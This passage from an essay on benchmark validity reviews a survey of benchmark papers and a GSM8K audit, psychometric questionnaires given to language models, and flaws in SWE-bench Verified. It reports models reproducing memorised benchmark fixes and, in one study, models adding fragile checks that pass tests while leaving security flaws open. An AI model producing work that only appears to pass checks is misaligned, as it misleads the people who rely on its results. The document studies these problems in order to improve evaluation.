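| Defines what it measures | 78.2% | Validity | 0.073 |
| Uses a contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition | Validity | 0.317 |
| Relies only on convenience sampling | 12.3% | Validity | 0.122 |
| Relies partly on convenience sampling | 27.0% | Validity | 0.122 |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% | Validity | 0.146 |
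| Offers evidence of its validity | 53.4% | Validity | 0.305 |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | Reliability | Not reported |

Only the last finding concerns noise. The others concern possible biases.

A contested definition is not necessarily a defect. Researchers disagree about what "harmlessness" means, but if a benchmark's makers say which meaning they chose, users can decide whether it suits them. Bean's team also suggests saying what does not count, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article for general readers, Bean, Hafner and colleagues wrote that about half of the papers gave no clear definition. This is consistent with the 78.2% figure only if contested definitions count as unclear.

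Using the codebook, the experts judged a paper's claims to be consistent with the scope of its own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18, and paired experts agreed well on this question (0.854). Benchmark makers therefore rarely claim to measure more than they define. However, a paper that defines reasoning broadly and then claims to measure reasoning passes this test even if its items are narrow. Problems are more likely to arise when benchmark makers turn the definition into items, or when other people later describe what the scores mean.

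The finding on real-world tasks matters mainly when benchmark results are used to predict performance in other settings. An artificial arithmetic problem may measure arithmetic well, but predicting performance at work requires a comparison with work. Writing a database query from a request in plain English is an example of a complete real-world task. Other benchmarks use mock shopping websites, exam-style science questions, or quizzes about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Only 23 papers compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. The experts marked another 119 benchmarks as already realistic. That is more than a quarter of the total, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of under 10% for complete real-world tasks.

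### Items that happen to exist

Benchmark designers have three alternatives to convenience sampling. They can draw items at random from a defined space of tasks, which was done at least partly for 17.1% of the benchmarks. They can filter a larger collection by stated rules (46.2%), or they can define the space and deliberately pick items from its different parts (55.2%). Bean's team calls this last method targeted sampling, and it comes closest to building a benchmark from a coverage map.

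Reusing exam questions is convenient, but it can leave gaps in what a benchmark covers. AIME problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, which is sensible for a competition without calculators. A benchmark that copies these problems has none with long, awkward numbers, although nobody decided that those were unimportant. A model that can multiply 12 by 15 but not 4,817 by 9,236 might lose no marks.

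Examiners rarely ask the same question in several different wordings, because a student who understands it once will usually understand it again. Language models are more sensitive to wording, so reworded questions would be informative when testing them, but a benchmark made from exam papers lacks such questions.

### GSM8K against the checklist

Bean's team turned its findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist, and applied them to GSM8K. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set of 8,500 problems in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). In a typical problem, Natalia sells hair clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem was included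 only if the two answers matched. The standard solutions take two to eight calculations.

| Recommendation | What GSM8K's makers did | What the audit would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Described school problems with basic arithmetic that probe "informal reasoning", and named reading comprehension and logical reasoning as sources of difficulty | An estimate of how much each problem demands of each skill |
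| Measure only the phenomenon | Gave their own model a calculator, since arithmetic slips could lower scores | Scoring that accepts an expression such as 48 + 24 and works it out, so that every model gets the same help |
| Construct a representative dataset | Gave the writers varied starting prompts and had people check the answers | Reworded versions of the problems |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Wrote new problems | Nothing |
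| Prepare for contamination | Published the problems without a hidden set | A hidden set, and a marker string that helps developers find leaked copies in training data |
| Use statistics to compare models | Used a large sample and reported standard deviations over several runs | Nothing |
| Analyse errors | Did not do this | A classification of mistakes, which later researchers produced and used to improve models |
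| Justify construct validity | Compared the set's quality and size with those of earlier sets | An account of how mathematics problems relate to logical reasoning |

The audit concludes that GSM8K is "generally valid" for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, but that the wider claim about logical reasoning needs more explanation. In the problem about Natalia's clips, for example, a model can fail by misreading "half as many", by getting 48 + 24 wrong, or by stopping at 24 without adding April's sales. All three mistakes are relevant to whether the model can do school word problems, which involve reading, calculating and planning. The first two are construct-irrelevant variance if the benchmark is meant to measure logical reasoning, and the score doesn't show how many of them there were.

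The wider claim also has a coverage problem, because arithmetic word problems barely test some of the skills that logical reasoning presumably includes. Examples are noticing that two statements contradict each other and seeing that a conclusion follows from "all" but not from "some". Discriminant evidence would also help, such as a finding that GSM8K scores correlate more strongly with scores on non-numerical logic puzzles than with scores on reading tests, but the audit doesn't cite any.

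Even the narrower verdict is a little generous, because varied starting prompts don't replace a comparison with a curriculum. Grade-school maths includes reading charts and drawing shapes, which text-only word problems leave out, so "grade-school arithmetic word problems" would be a safer description. The audit also cites a study in which models did markedly worse on new problems of the same type, probably because they had seen the originals in training. A high GSM8K score from such a model is weak evidence of ability even on word problems. The benchmark may have been valid for this purpose in 2021 and become less so as its problems spread.

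### How well the review measures benchmarks

The agreement between the review's experts is worryingly low. The mean kappa over 30 questions was 0.524, which the team describes as moderate, and that average includes easy questions, such as whether the benchmark is publicly available (0.939). The two experts agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper explicitly defines its phenomenon. They would have agreed about 66% of the time if each had said yes to a random 78% of papers. The 54% is rough because the sample is small, but a different group of experts could easily have reached a figure well away from the review's 78.2%.

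Experts also agreed poorly about sampling, with a kappa of only 0.122 under a lenient rule. They could select several sampling methods for each paper, and two experts counted as agreeing if their choices overlapped by more than 30%. Whether a paper contains error bars should be easier to judge, but the review reports no agreement score for the 16.0% figure.

Some of the numbers also conflict. In the results section, 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling and another 27.0% used it in part, for a total of 39.3%, but the total in the recommendations is 27.0%. Slightly under half of the definitions are contested according to the text, but the codebook lists 225 as contested and 203 as widely agreed, which would make contested definitions the majority. These conflicts don't change the general picture, since even if 65% of papers offered evidence of validity instead of 53.4%, about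 a third would still offer none. But the percentages aren't reliable enough to detect a change of a few points from one year to the next.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so at least 84% would have had a weakness even if they had done everything else perfectly. The finding that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area is therefore less damning than it sounds.

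The sample also has gaps. The team acknowledges that it missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialist journals and conferences. The search would have missed GSM8K even if one of the six conferences had published it, because neither its title nor its abstract contains the word "benchmark". In a check on 50 papers, GPT-4o mini, which did the automated screening, kept eight of the nine that people would have kept. If that rate is typical, about 55 relevant papers are missing. The review counts each paper once, however many developers use its benchmark. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 3,765 benchmarks of which only a small minority came into wide use, so the review's percentages mostly describe benchmarks that few people rely on.

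The biggest limitation is that the codebook records what papers report. The 53.4% includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. A well-reported benchmark can also have a defect that its makers have not noticed. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that seemed very good at spotting collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. When researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, its performance fell by more than 20%. Its developers could have defined the condition precisely and sampled patients at random without discovering this. An error analysis might have revealed it, which is a good reason to include one on the checklist.

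A test may be good even if the paper describing it includes no discussion of validity. A completed checklist is useful mainly because it gives readers specific claims to dispute.

### Have new benchmarks improved?

Nobody appears to have applied the codebook to benchmarks from 2026, so the evidence is piecemeal. Some builders use the recommendations. *CRAwLeR* (2026), which introduces a test of legal text search, uses them to criticise how earlier benchmarks in its area chose their items and to argue that those benchmarks never properly defined what they measured. Others follow a different list. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports against the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers whether the tasks and scoring are sound and how the results are reported. The paper describes run-to-run variation, keeps the agent away from the hidden test data, and names the lack of a human baseline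 as its main gap. Counting only papers that cite Bean's team would miss careful work like this.

In Anand's audit of papers from 2024 to 2026 that used a language model to judge competing systems, about 46% reported uncertainty and about 20% reported any replication. The earlier review's figure for uncertainty was 16.0%, but the two figures aren't comparable because Anand sampled a different kind of paper and had a language model do the coding.

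Builders of safety benchmarks can be open about uncertainty in their labels while leaving the concept of safety vague. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) cites a study of 210 safety benchmarks in which 94% disclosed uncertainty about their labels, often by setting a minimum level of agreement between annotators. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 143 of the benchmarks it reviewed, or 68%, test single isolated exchanges with a model, and that the concept of safety behind them remains under-specified. That review appeared in January 2026, so few of its benchmarks can have been designed using the new checklist.

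The clearest change is at NeurIPS, which had published the review in its Datasets & Benchmarks track and in 2026 renamed that track Evaluations & Datasets. In announcing the change, NeurIPS (2026) asked authors to explain what claims their dataset should support, under what assumptions, and with what limitations, which is close to asking for a validity argument. Its reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) also tell reviewers to judge how rigorously a benchmark's makers designed its tasks and selected its items. But the mandatory checks for benchmark papers cover anonymity, code and dataset documentation, and none requires evidence of construct validity. The track sent acceptance decisions to authors on September 24, 2026, and an audit of the accepted papers would be the first good test of whether the new wording has had any effect.

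## Human attitude tests given to language models

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested three questionnaires that psychologists had written for people. It measured, on the same models, whether the scores were consistent and whether they predicted anything outside the test. Reading a benchmark's paper can show which checks its makers reported, but these two properties have to be measured. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has 22 statements, such as "Women are too easily offended". The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale has eight questions about Black people's position in society, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items about care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. The 17 models answered each item separately by choosing from numbered options.

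Language models learn from text by countless authors and may pick up those authors' values and prejudices. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Psychometrics* that standard questionnaires could therefore serve as diagnostic tools for models. If they are right, a few dozen questions could replace much slower tests of how a model treats its users.

### How consistent the answers were

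Jung and colleagues measured reliability as the share of answers that stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter. They reworded every item, using drafts from GPT-5 that two researchers corrected. They reversed the answer options, so that a scale from "1: strongly disagree" to "5: strongly agree" started with 5. They also ended the prompt with "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:". Because models' outputs are partly random, the team ran everything five times with different random seeds. The averages below come from the study's results for individual models.

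| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| Reversed option order | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.91 |
| Changed punctuation | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.61 to 1.00 |

People also change some of their answers when a question is reworded. To measure how often, the team had 150 Americans answer both versions and excluded six who failed attention checks. Most models were within the human range, though some fell outside it on the racism scale. The standard was lenient, because the team counted a model as outside the range only if it would be a statistical outlier among the participants. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 99% of people fall within such a range, so a model could pass while being less consistent than almost everyone in the sample.

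When the answer options were reversed, the models were expected to keep nearly all their answers, because earlier research had found that option order hardly affects people. The team did not test this on its own participants. The models kept far fewer answers than expected. On the sexism questionnaire, Llama 3.1 8B kept 27% and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19%. On average, reversing the options reduced consistency about as much as rewording the items, which is worrying because reversal doesn't change a question's meaning.

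The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, kept all its answers on the racism scale when the punctuation changed and none when the order was reversed. This would happen if it chose options by their position in the list. An evaluator who changed only the punctuation would have judged it perfectly reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model, kept 64% of its answers on the same scale after the punctuation change and 70% after each of the other two changes. Punctuation is unlikely to affect an opinion, so most of these differences are probably chance variation between runs.

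### Questionnaires against questionnaires, and against behaviour

Jung and colleagues called the overall reliability moderate. To look for convergent evidence of validity, meaning agreement with related measures, they used three predictions from research on people. One is based on the finding that people who value authority are more likely to show benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. The intervals below are approximate and treat the 17 models as independent.

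| Prediction | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism rises with racism | 0.47 | −0.03 to 0.78 |
| Benevolent sexism rises with respect for authority | 0.43 | −0.08 to 0.76 |
| Hostile sexism falls as concern for fairness rises | −0.37 | −0.73 to 0.15 |

All three correlations have the predicted sign, but every interval includes zero. Another version of the paper gives 0.53, 0.43 and −0.28, which shows how easily such estimates change. The real uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest, because the models come from a few related families. Five are versions of Qwen, for example, and four are sizes of Gemma 3. Larger samples are possible. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a personality inventory to 244 models. With that many independent models, a correlation of 0.47 would have an interval of about 0.36 to 0.56.

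For criterion evidence, the team compared each questionnaire with a task that people might really give a model:

- *Sexism.* Each model wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with matching ages and occupations. The score was higher if letters for men had more words like "leader" and "brilliant", and letters for women more words like "warm" and "hardworking".
- *Racism.* Each model recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who described themselves as white or black. The score was the difference in the neighbourhoods' average prosperity, based on census figures such as income and unemployment.
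- *Morality.* Each model gave advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to obey a boss who wants to keep colleagues uninformed about an event. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the relevant moral value.

This comparison covers 16 models and excludes one that did not follow the task instructions well enough. Jung and colleagues describe the correlations between questionnaire results and behaviour as negative for sexism and racism, ranging from weak to strong, and as negative or weakly positive for the moral values. With 16 models, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.5 before its 95% interval excludes zero, so the true correlations behind the weak results could easily have the opposite sign. The strong negative correlations are harder to attribute to noise, which weakens correlations but doesn't usually turn a positive one into a strong negative one.

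A developer who chose the model with the lowest racism score could therefore end up with one of the models that steer Black users most strongly towards poorer neighbourhoods, and could not have predicted this from the convergent evidence alone.

### Why questionnaires can agree with each other

The benevolent sexism and authority questionnaires both consist of short statements rated on a scale, so a habit in using the scale will affect both scores. A model with no attitudes may still tend to agree with whatever it reads. Agreement raises the score on 8 of the 11 benevolent sexism statements and on every authority item, since none of the authority items is reverse-scored. If models differ in how readily they agree, the two scores will correlate across models, as predicted, even if neither measures an attitude.

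A tendency to agree with statements can't fully explain the results, because it would raise scores for both hostile sexism and concern for fairness, and those scores were negatively correlated. A tendency to give socially acceptable answers fits better, since the acceptable response is to reject sexism and racism and to endorse fairness. Models could produce this pattern even if they differed only in how well they identified the acceptable answer.

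This kind of habit can also make a test look reliable. If a model answers 4 out of 5 to everything, six statements worded in the same direction will get identical scores, and the scale will seem perfectly consistent. If three of them are reverse-scored, their 4s become 2s and the consistency disappears. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) found this effect in 56 models. A questionnaire's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on the proportion of its items for which the trait and the response habit pushed answers in opposite directions. The bias was smaller in more capable models but did not disappear. Today's models may therefore do better than the ones Jung and colleagues tested, the newest of which date from 2025.

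Models can also infer what a question is about. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models two questionnaires about values and two about personality. They also calculated how likely each model was to produce each of 520 prewritten replies to real requests for help or advice. Earlier research had linked these replies to values and traits by asking 681 people how closely each reply resembled their own thinking. This let Song and colleagues rank the ten values and the five traits for each model, both by questionnaire score and by the probability of the matching replies.

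| Rankings compared | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

These are average correlations within a model, whereas those from Jung and colleagues compare different models. A ranking of five traits is a coarse measure, and individual results for personality range from −0.80 to 0.90. But the gap between the first row and the others was larger than chance would explain. The questionnaires did help predict which replies people identified with, so the replies have some relation to the questionnaires.

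To find out why the questionnaires agreed so well, Song and colleagues asked the models which value or trait each item measured. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models' average scores were 0.69 to 0.83 for the four questionnaires but only 0.09 for the replies. The trait being measured is obvious in a statement about having "a forgiving nature" (agreeableness), but not in a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a regular cinema night with a friend.

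They then rewrote the items to be less obvious. For instance, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality questionnaire, the share of variation in answers that the intended trait explained fell from 49% to 24%, with drops in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, it fell from 53% to 43%, with drops in only five models, which could be chance. The models could still identify most of the rewritten items, so hiding the cues better might have had a larger effect. But some of the drop may have occurred because indirect items can be poorer measures of the trait, and people might also answer them less consistently.

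A model with no attitudes could use the wording of the questions to reproduce the correlations that psychologists expect. Hommel and Arslan (2025) used a language model to predict, from wording alone, how strongly people's scores on different psychological scales correlate. On new items its accuracy was 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and it predicted the scales' reliability equally well. If the correlation between two questionnaires can be predicted from their wording, finding it in a language model's answers is weak evidence that the model has the attitudes they measure.

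### Are letters and housing advice good criteria?

A test can correlate poorly with a criterion because the criterion is flawed. For example, the "communal" word list for the reference letters is supposed to capture stereotypes about women, but it includes "her" and "him" and not "his". English uses "her" for a woman where it would use either "him" or "his" for a man, so letters about women will contain more words from the list even if they are otherwise identical.

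The test counts "her" and "him" as communal words but not "his", so letters that differ only in their pronouns can still score as sexist. For example, two 300-word letters might each have ten other communal words, with "her" 12 times in Kelly's letter, and "his" nine times and "him" three times in Joseph's. The communal count is then 22 for Kelly and 13 for Joseph, which gives an odds ratio of 1.75, where 1 means no difference. Averaged with four other word categories that show no difference, this gives a sexism score of 1.15, even though the letters contain no stereotypes. The models' actual scores range from 1.42 to 1.75. Some models use more pronouns than others, so the flaw could affect their scores by different amounts and change the ranking.

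The housing task has a different problem, because a model can only steer people towards particular neighbourhoods if it has information about them. The gap between recommendations for white and Black users grew from 0.86 in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 3.21 in the largest. For Gemma 3 1B it was 0.01, which probably reflects a lack of information about American cities more than fairness. Larger models also tended to get lower racism scores on the questionnaire. Size alone could therefore produce the negative correlation, if larger models have more information about neighbourhoods and are better at identifying the acceptable answer. This makes the housing score a weaker measure of racist attitudes, but the larger models still give Black users worse advice.

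The models hardly differed in the advice task. On fairness, their scores ranged only from 0.59 to 0.71, and the standard deviation between runs of the same model was as high as 0.08. Differences this small are hard for any questionnaire to predict. GPT-4o's judgements matched human ones only 88% of the time. Some dilemmas are also an odd fit for the questionnaire. One purity dilemma concerns whether to confront a friend about body odour, while the questionnaire's purity items include chastity and acting in a way God would approve of.

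If sexism and racism go together in models as they do in people, and the two tasks measure them, then models whose letters are more stereotyped should also show more racial steering. In the published scores for the 16 models, the correlation between the two tasks is only about 0.10, with an interval from roughly −0.43 to 0.58, so the behavioural measures do not clearly support each other either. The study is good evidence against using the questionnaires to predict these two behaviours, but much weaker evidence about whether the questionnaires measure sexism or racism in general.

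### Studies with better results

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) reported the most positive earlier results in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models a 300-item personality test and a 44-item one. For the best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, matching traits on the two tests correlated 0.90 on average. For models not trained to follow instructions, the correlations were near zero. The 300-item test also correlated as expected with tests of traits such as aggression and creativity, but those tests were also questionnaires.

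Serapio-García and colleagues recognised that a shared method could explain such results, so they had four models write social media posts and used separate software to rate the personality expressed in them. Questionnaire scores and post ratings had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. This looks like the agreement with behaviour that Jung and colleagues did not find.

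However, Jung and colleagues compared models with one another, each answering as itself, while Serapio-García and colleagues looked at how a single model varied as its instructions changed. In the main test, they gave each model 1,250 combinations of short biographies and question formats. For the posts, they used 2,250 prompts that told the model what personality to show, for instance to be extremely talkative or a bit lazy. A model that follows such an instruction will do so in both the questionnaire and the posts, so the two will correlate. Similarly, if an actor played a shy character one night and a loud one the next, and filled in a questionnaire in character each time, the answers would predict the performances very well but reveal little about the actor's own personality.

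The two sets of results are compatible. The 0.67 figure supports using a questionnaire to check whether a model has adopted a personality described to it, but not to predict how the model will behave without that description or to choose between two models by their scores.

Even the narrower use may depend on how explicit the instruction is. Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, an elderly or left-wing person, without naming any values. On the longer values questionnaire, the models' answers shifted in roughly the same direction as those of real people in such groups, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. The probabilities of the realistic replies also shifted, but with an average similarity of −0.03.

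### Is there an attitude to measure?

The two designs reflect a disagreement about whether a language model corresponds to one person or a population in a psychological study. If a model is like one person, researchers need many models to validate a test, and the available ones are few and closely related. If it is like a population, researchers can create as many respondents as they want by varying the prompt, but the results may depend on which respondents they create. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, point out that a test that is valid in one population may not be valid in another. They found that the personality items that varied together in models' answers did not form the same groups as in people's answers.

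A model may also have no general attitude. It could write stereotyped letters because it learned from stereotyped letters, and reject sexist statements because its developer trained it to, without any shared attitude causing both. Borsboom and colleagues hold that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and affects the results. By that standard, a sexism questionnaire would be invalid for such a model even if its answers were consistent, and better wording would not help.

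Researchers could investigate this without settling what an attitude is. Jung and colleagues used one task for each construct, so they could not check whether models that show one sign of sexism also show others. Researchers could add tasks such as recommending people for promotion or suggesting salaries, and see whether the same models favour men in all of them. If they do, there is a general tendency that a questionnaire could predict. If they don't, a single sexism score would hide differences that matter to users, and a developer would have to test letters, promotions and salaries separately.

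## SWE-bench Verified and the claim to measure software engineering

Programming ability should be easier to measure than an attitude, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. SWE-bench Verified relies on this to test models on 500 problems from real software projects. After its release in August 2024, AI companies routinely cited their models' scores as evidence of progress in software engineering. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other companies to stop too. By September 2026 the best score on Vals AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, was 97.0%, and Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models.

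### From issue to score

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, people report bugs and request features in notes called issues. To resolve an issue, someone proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Each SWE-bench item comes from an issue resolved this way. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's repository (its collected code) as it was before the fix. It explores the code and writes a patch, a set of changes to the files.

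OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. A model gets credit only if its code passes every test in two sets it has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the original fix, so it catches damage to unrelated features. In one item, a function in Django, a framework for building websites, queries the database during a login even when there is no username. The original fix added two lines that make the function stop early, but a model can get credit for a different fix.

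The first SWE-bench, released in 2023, had 2,294 items, and many were unfair. Some tests required details that nobody could guess, some issues were too vague, and some tests failed for reasons such as the wrong version of Python. To create the Verified set, software developers reviewed 1,699 of the items, three to an item, and OpenAI kept 500. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers took part.

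The review removed many items that a competent programmer could not have passed. But filtering cannot add kinds of work missing from the original collection or keep public code out of training data. Reviewers also cannot foresee every correct solution that a test would reject.

### Twelve projects in one language

All 500 items come from 12 open-source Python repositories. Django supplies 231 of them, or 46%, while Flask, another web framework, supplies one. Improving by ten points on the Django items therefore raises a model's overall score by 4.6 points, while solving the Flask item raises it by 0.2.

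The fixes are also small. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied three of the repositories and found that the human patches in its sample changed about 17 lines on average. Software engineering also includes designing new systems, working in other programming languages and finding out what a client needs. A benchmark without such tasks underrepresents the construct, even if models score well on it.

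Later benchmarks fill some of these gaps. The SWE-bench team has released a set of 300 items from 42 repositories in nine programming languages. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests models on private code licensed from businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%, far below the 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks may simply be harder, and there are only ten of them. Specific Labs ran each of eight model setups eight times on every task, which measures performance on those ten tasks fairly precisely but gives only a rough idea of performance on company code in general.

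### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI audited 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one item involves changing pylint, a tool for analysing Python code, to use a program's type labels when it draws diagrams. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which is not named in the issue. A working solution that uses another name fails before the tests can check what it does.

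In another 26 items, the tests covered features that the issue did not describe. For example, an item from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the tests check all three that the original pull request fixed. The remaining seven items had miscellaneous faults. Such faults add irrelevant difficulty, since guessing a function's name is not an engineering skill.

The 82 items make up 16.4% of the benchmark, more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If all of them were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so if Vals AI used all 500 items with the original tests, the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. In that case, either the faults were less serious than OpenAI's engineers thought, or the model could somehow predict what the tests required.

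METR found fewer wrongly rejected patches. Its reviewers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. With only 27 issues, the true share could be as high as 19% even if METR had chosen them at random, which it had not. The two results are also compatible because OpenAI picked items that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests. However, auditing items that a model often fails is a poor way to find tests that are too lenient.

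### Answers in the training data

The tests are hidden while the model works, but the issues, fixes and tests are all public, and AI companies train on public code. One Django item requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not ask for. While solving it, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1, which was correct.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. Those items are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Exposure to the benchmark could produce a rise of that size, but OpenAI did not show that it caused this one.

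To test whether models had seen the benchmark's items before, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each item for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one item's description and fix from its ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and quoted the programmer's comment above it word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the issue. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some items, but they don't show how many items each model remembered or how much this raised its score.

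Some knowledge of Django is part of a web developer's skill, but remembering the fix for a particular bug is not, so exposure to the fixes makes the items easier for reasons unrelated to that skill. A model that remembers `get_annotation` can also pass an item with a faulty test that an equally good programmer without that memory would fail. Exposure raises the average score and faulty tests lower it, but both make differences between models depend more on memory.

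### Patches that pass but would not be merged

METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects, to review patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The patches included 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch, and decided whether they would merge it or ask for changes.

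The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Its published averages imply that the tests passed about 58% of the models' patches and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after this adjustment. The adjusted gap is 24 points. The 68% has a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But even at 54%, the gap would still be about 16 points.

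Some rejected patches had poor style or did not follow the project's conventions. A score that leaves out readability and maintainability underrepresents software engineering. Other rejected patches broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue. When tests pass these patches, the model gets credit for work it has not done.

More recent models have similar problems with security. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex, serious vulnerabilities. The models often closed only some of the attack routes, or added fragile checks that passed the tests but left the underlying flaw in place.

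METR's study is evidence against reading a 60% score as "resolves 60% of real issues", but METR does not conclude that models cannot write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might fix many of the style problems.

### Why rerunning the benchmark doesn't help

| Defect | Type | What happens in a rerun |
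|---|---|---|
| Twelve repositories, one language | Construct underrepresentation | The model gets the same items |
| Tests that reject correct patches | Irrelevant difficulty | The same solutions fail |
| Exposure in training | Irrelevant ease | The model still has what it learned |
| A lower pass mark than maintainers use | Underrepresentation if the patch works but is hard to maintain; irrelevant ease if it is broken | The same kinds of patch pass |

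Repeated attempts do not fix a faulty test, just as they do not fix a wrong answer key. OpenAI's 64 attempts per item helped find the items that o3 kept failing, but engineers could not tell from the results alone whether those items were hard or broken, so they had to read the tests.

Scores also depend on the testing setup. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the test environment, the limits on how much text a model could process, and the software that gives models their tools and instructions. Scores rose significantly. Comparing a model tested before the upgrade with one tested afterwards would partly measure the upgrade, and the right way to find out how much is to rerun the older model.

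### What the scores were good for

OpenAI still thinks that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release. This is plausible because the faulty items matter much less before models have solved most of the sound ones. A model that scores 30% leaves 350 items unsolved, so the 82 faulty items can account for at most 23% of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% leaves about 96 unsolved, and the faulty items could account for 86% of those.

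METR's results also support the defence, because the maintainers' acceptance rates rose across successive models. These rates may have risen about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference largely disappears when METR includes only models that were the best available at release.

Comparisons between companies were less trustworthy. METR estimated the length of task that each model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a human would need. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 when judged by the tests, at 39 minutes to 35, but behind when judged by the maintainers, at 2 minutes to 4. These estimates are rough, and METR warns against relying on them for anything beyond the large difference between the two standards. But METR also found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, which makes the reversal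 believable. In 2025 the benchmark could support the claim that models were getting better at fixing bugs in Python projects, but it was much weaker evidence about which company's model was better at software engineering.

### Grading for a merge

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) presented a benchmark meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Developers who maintain 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and listed what they would look for in a patch. Some criteria are blockers, such as fixing the bug without breaking anything else, and a patch that misses any blocker scores zero. A patch that meets them all gets a weighted score that also reflects qualities such as style and readability.

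Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses 55% more repositories and 43% more blockers, and its tasks require larger changes. It also tests thoroughness more heavily. If an issue reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a closely related part, the model should fix both.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on this version. The score is an average mark, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. Failed patches score zero and no patch can score above 100%, so at least 49.1% of the patches met all the blockers. If those patches earned 80% of the available marks on average, the share was about 61%.

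FrontierCode addresses the low pass mark more directly than the other three defects. Besides checking behaviour and style, it limits which files a patch may change. It also runs the model's own tests on the original, broken code, where tests that detect the bug should fail.

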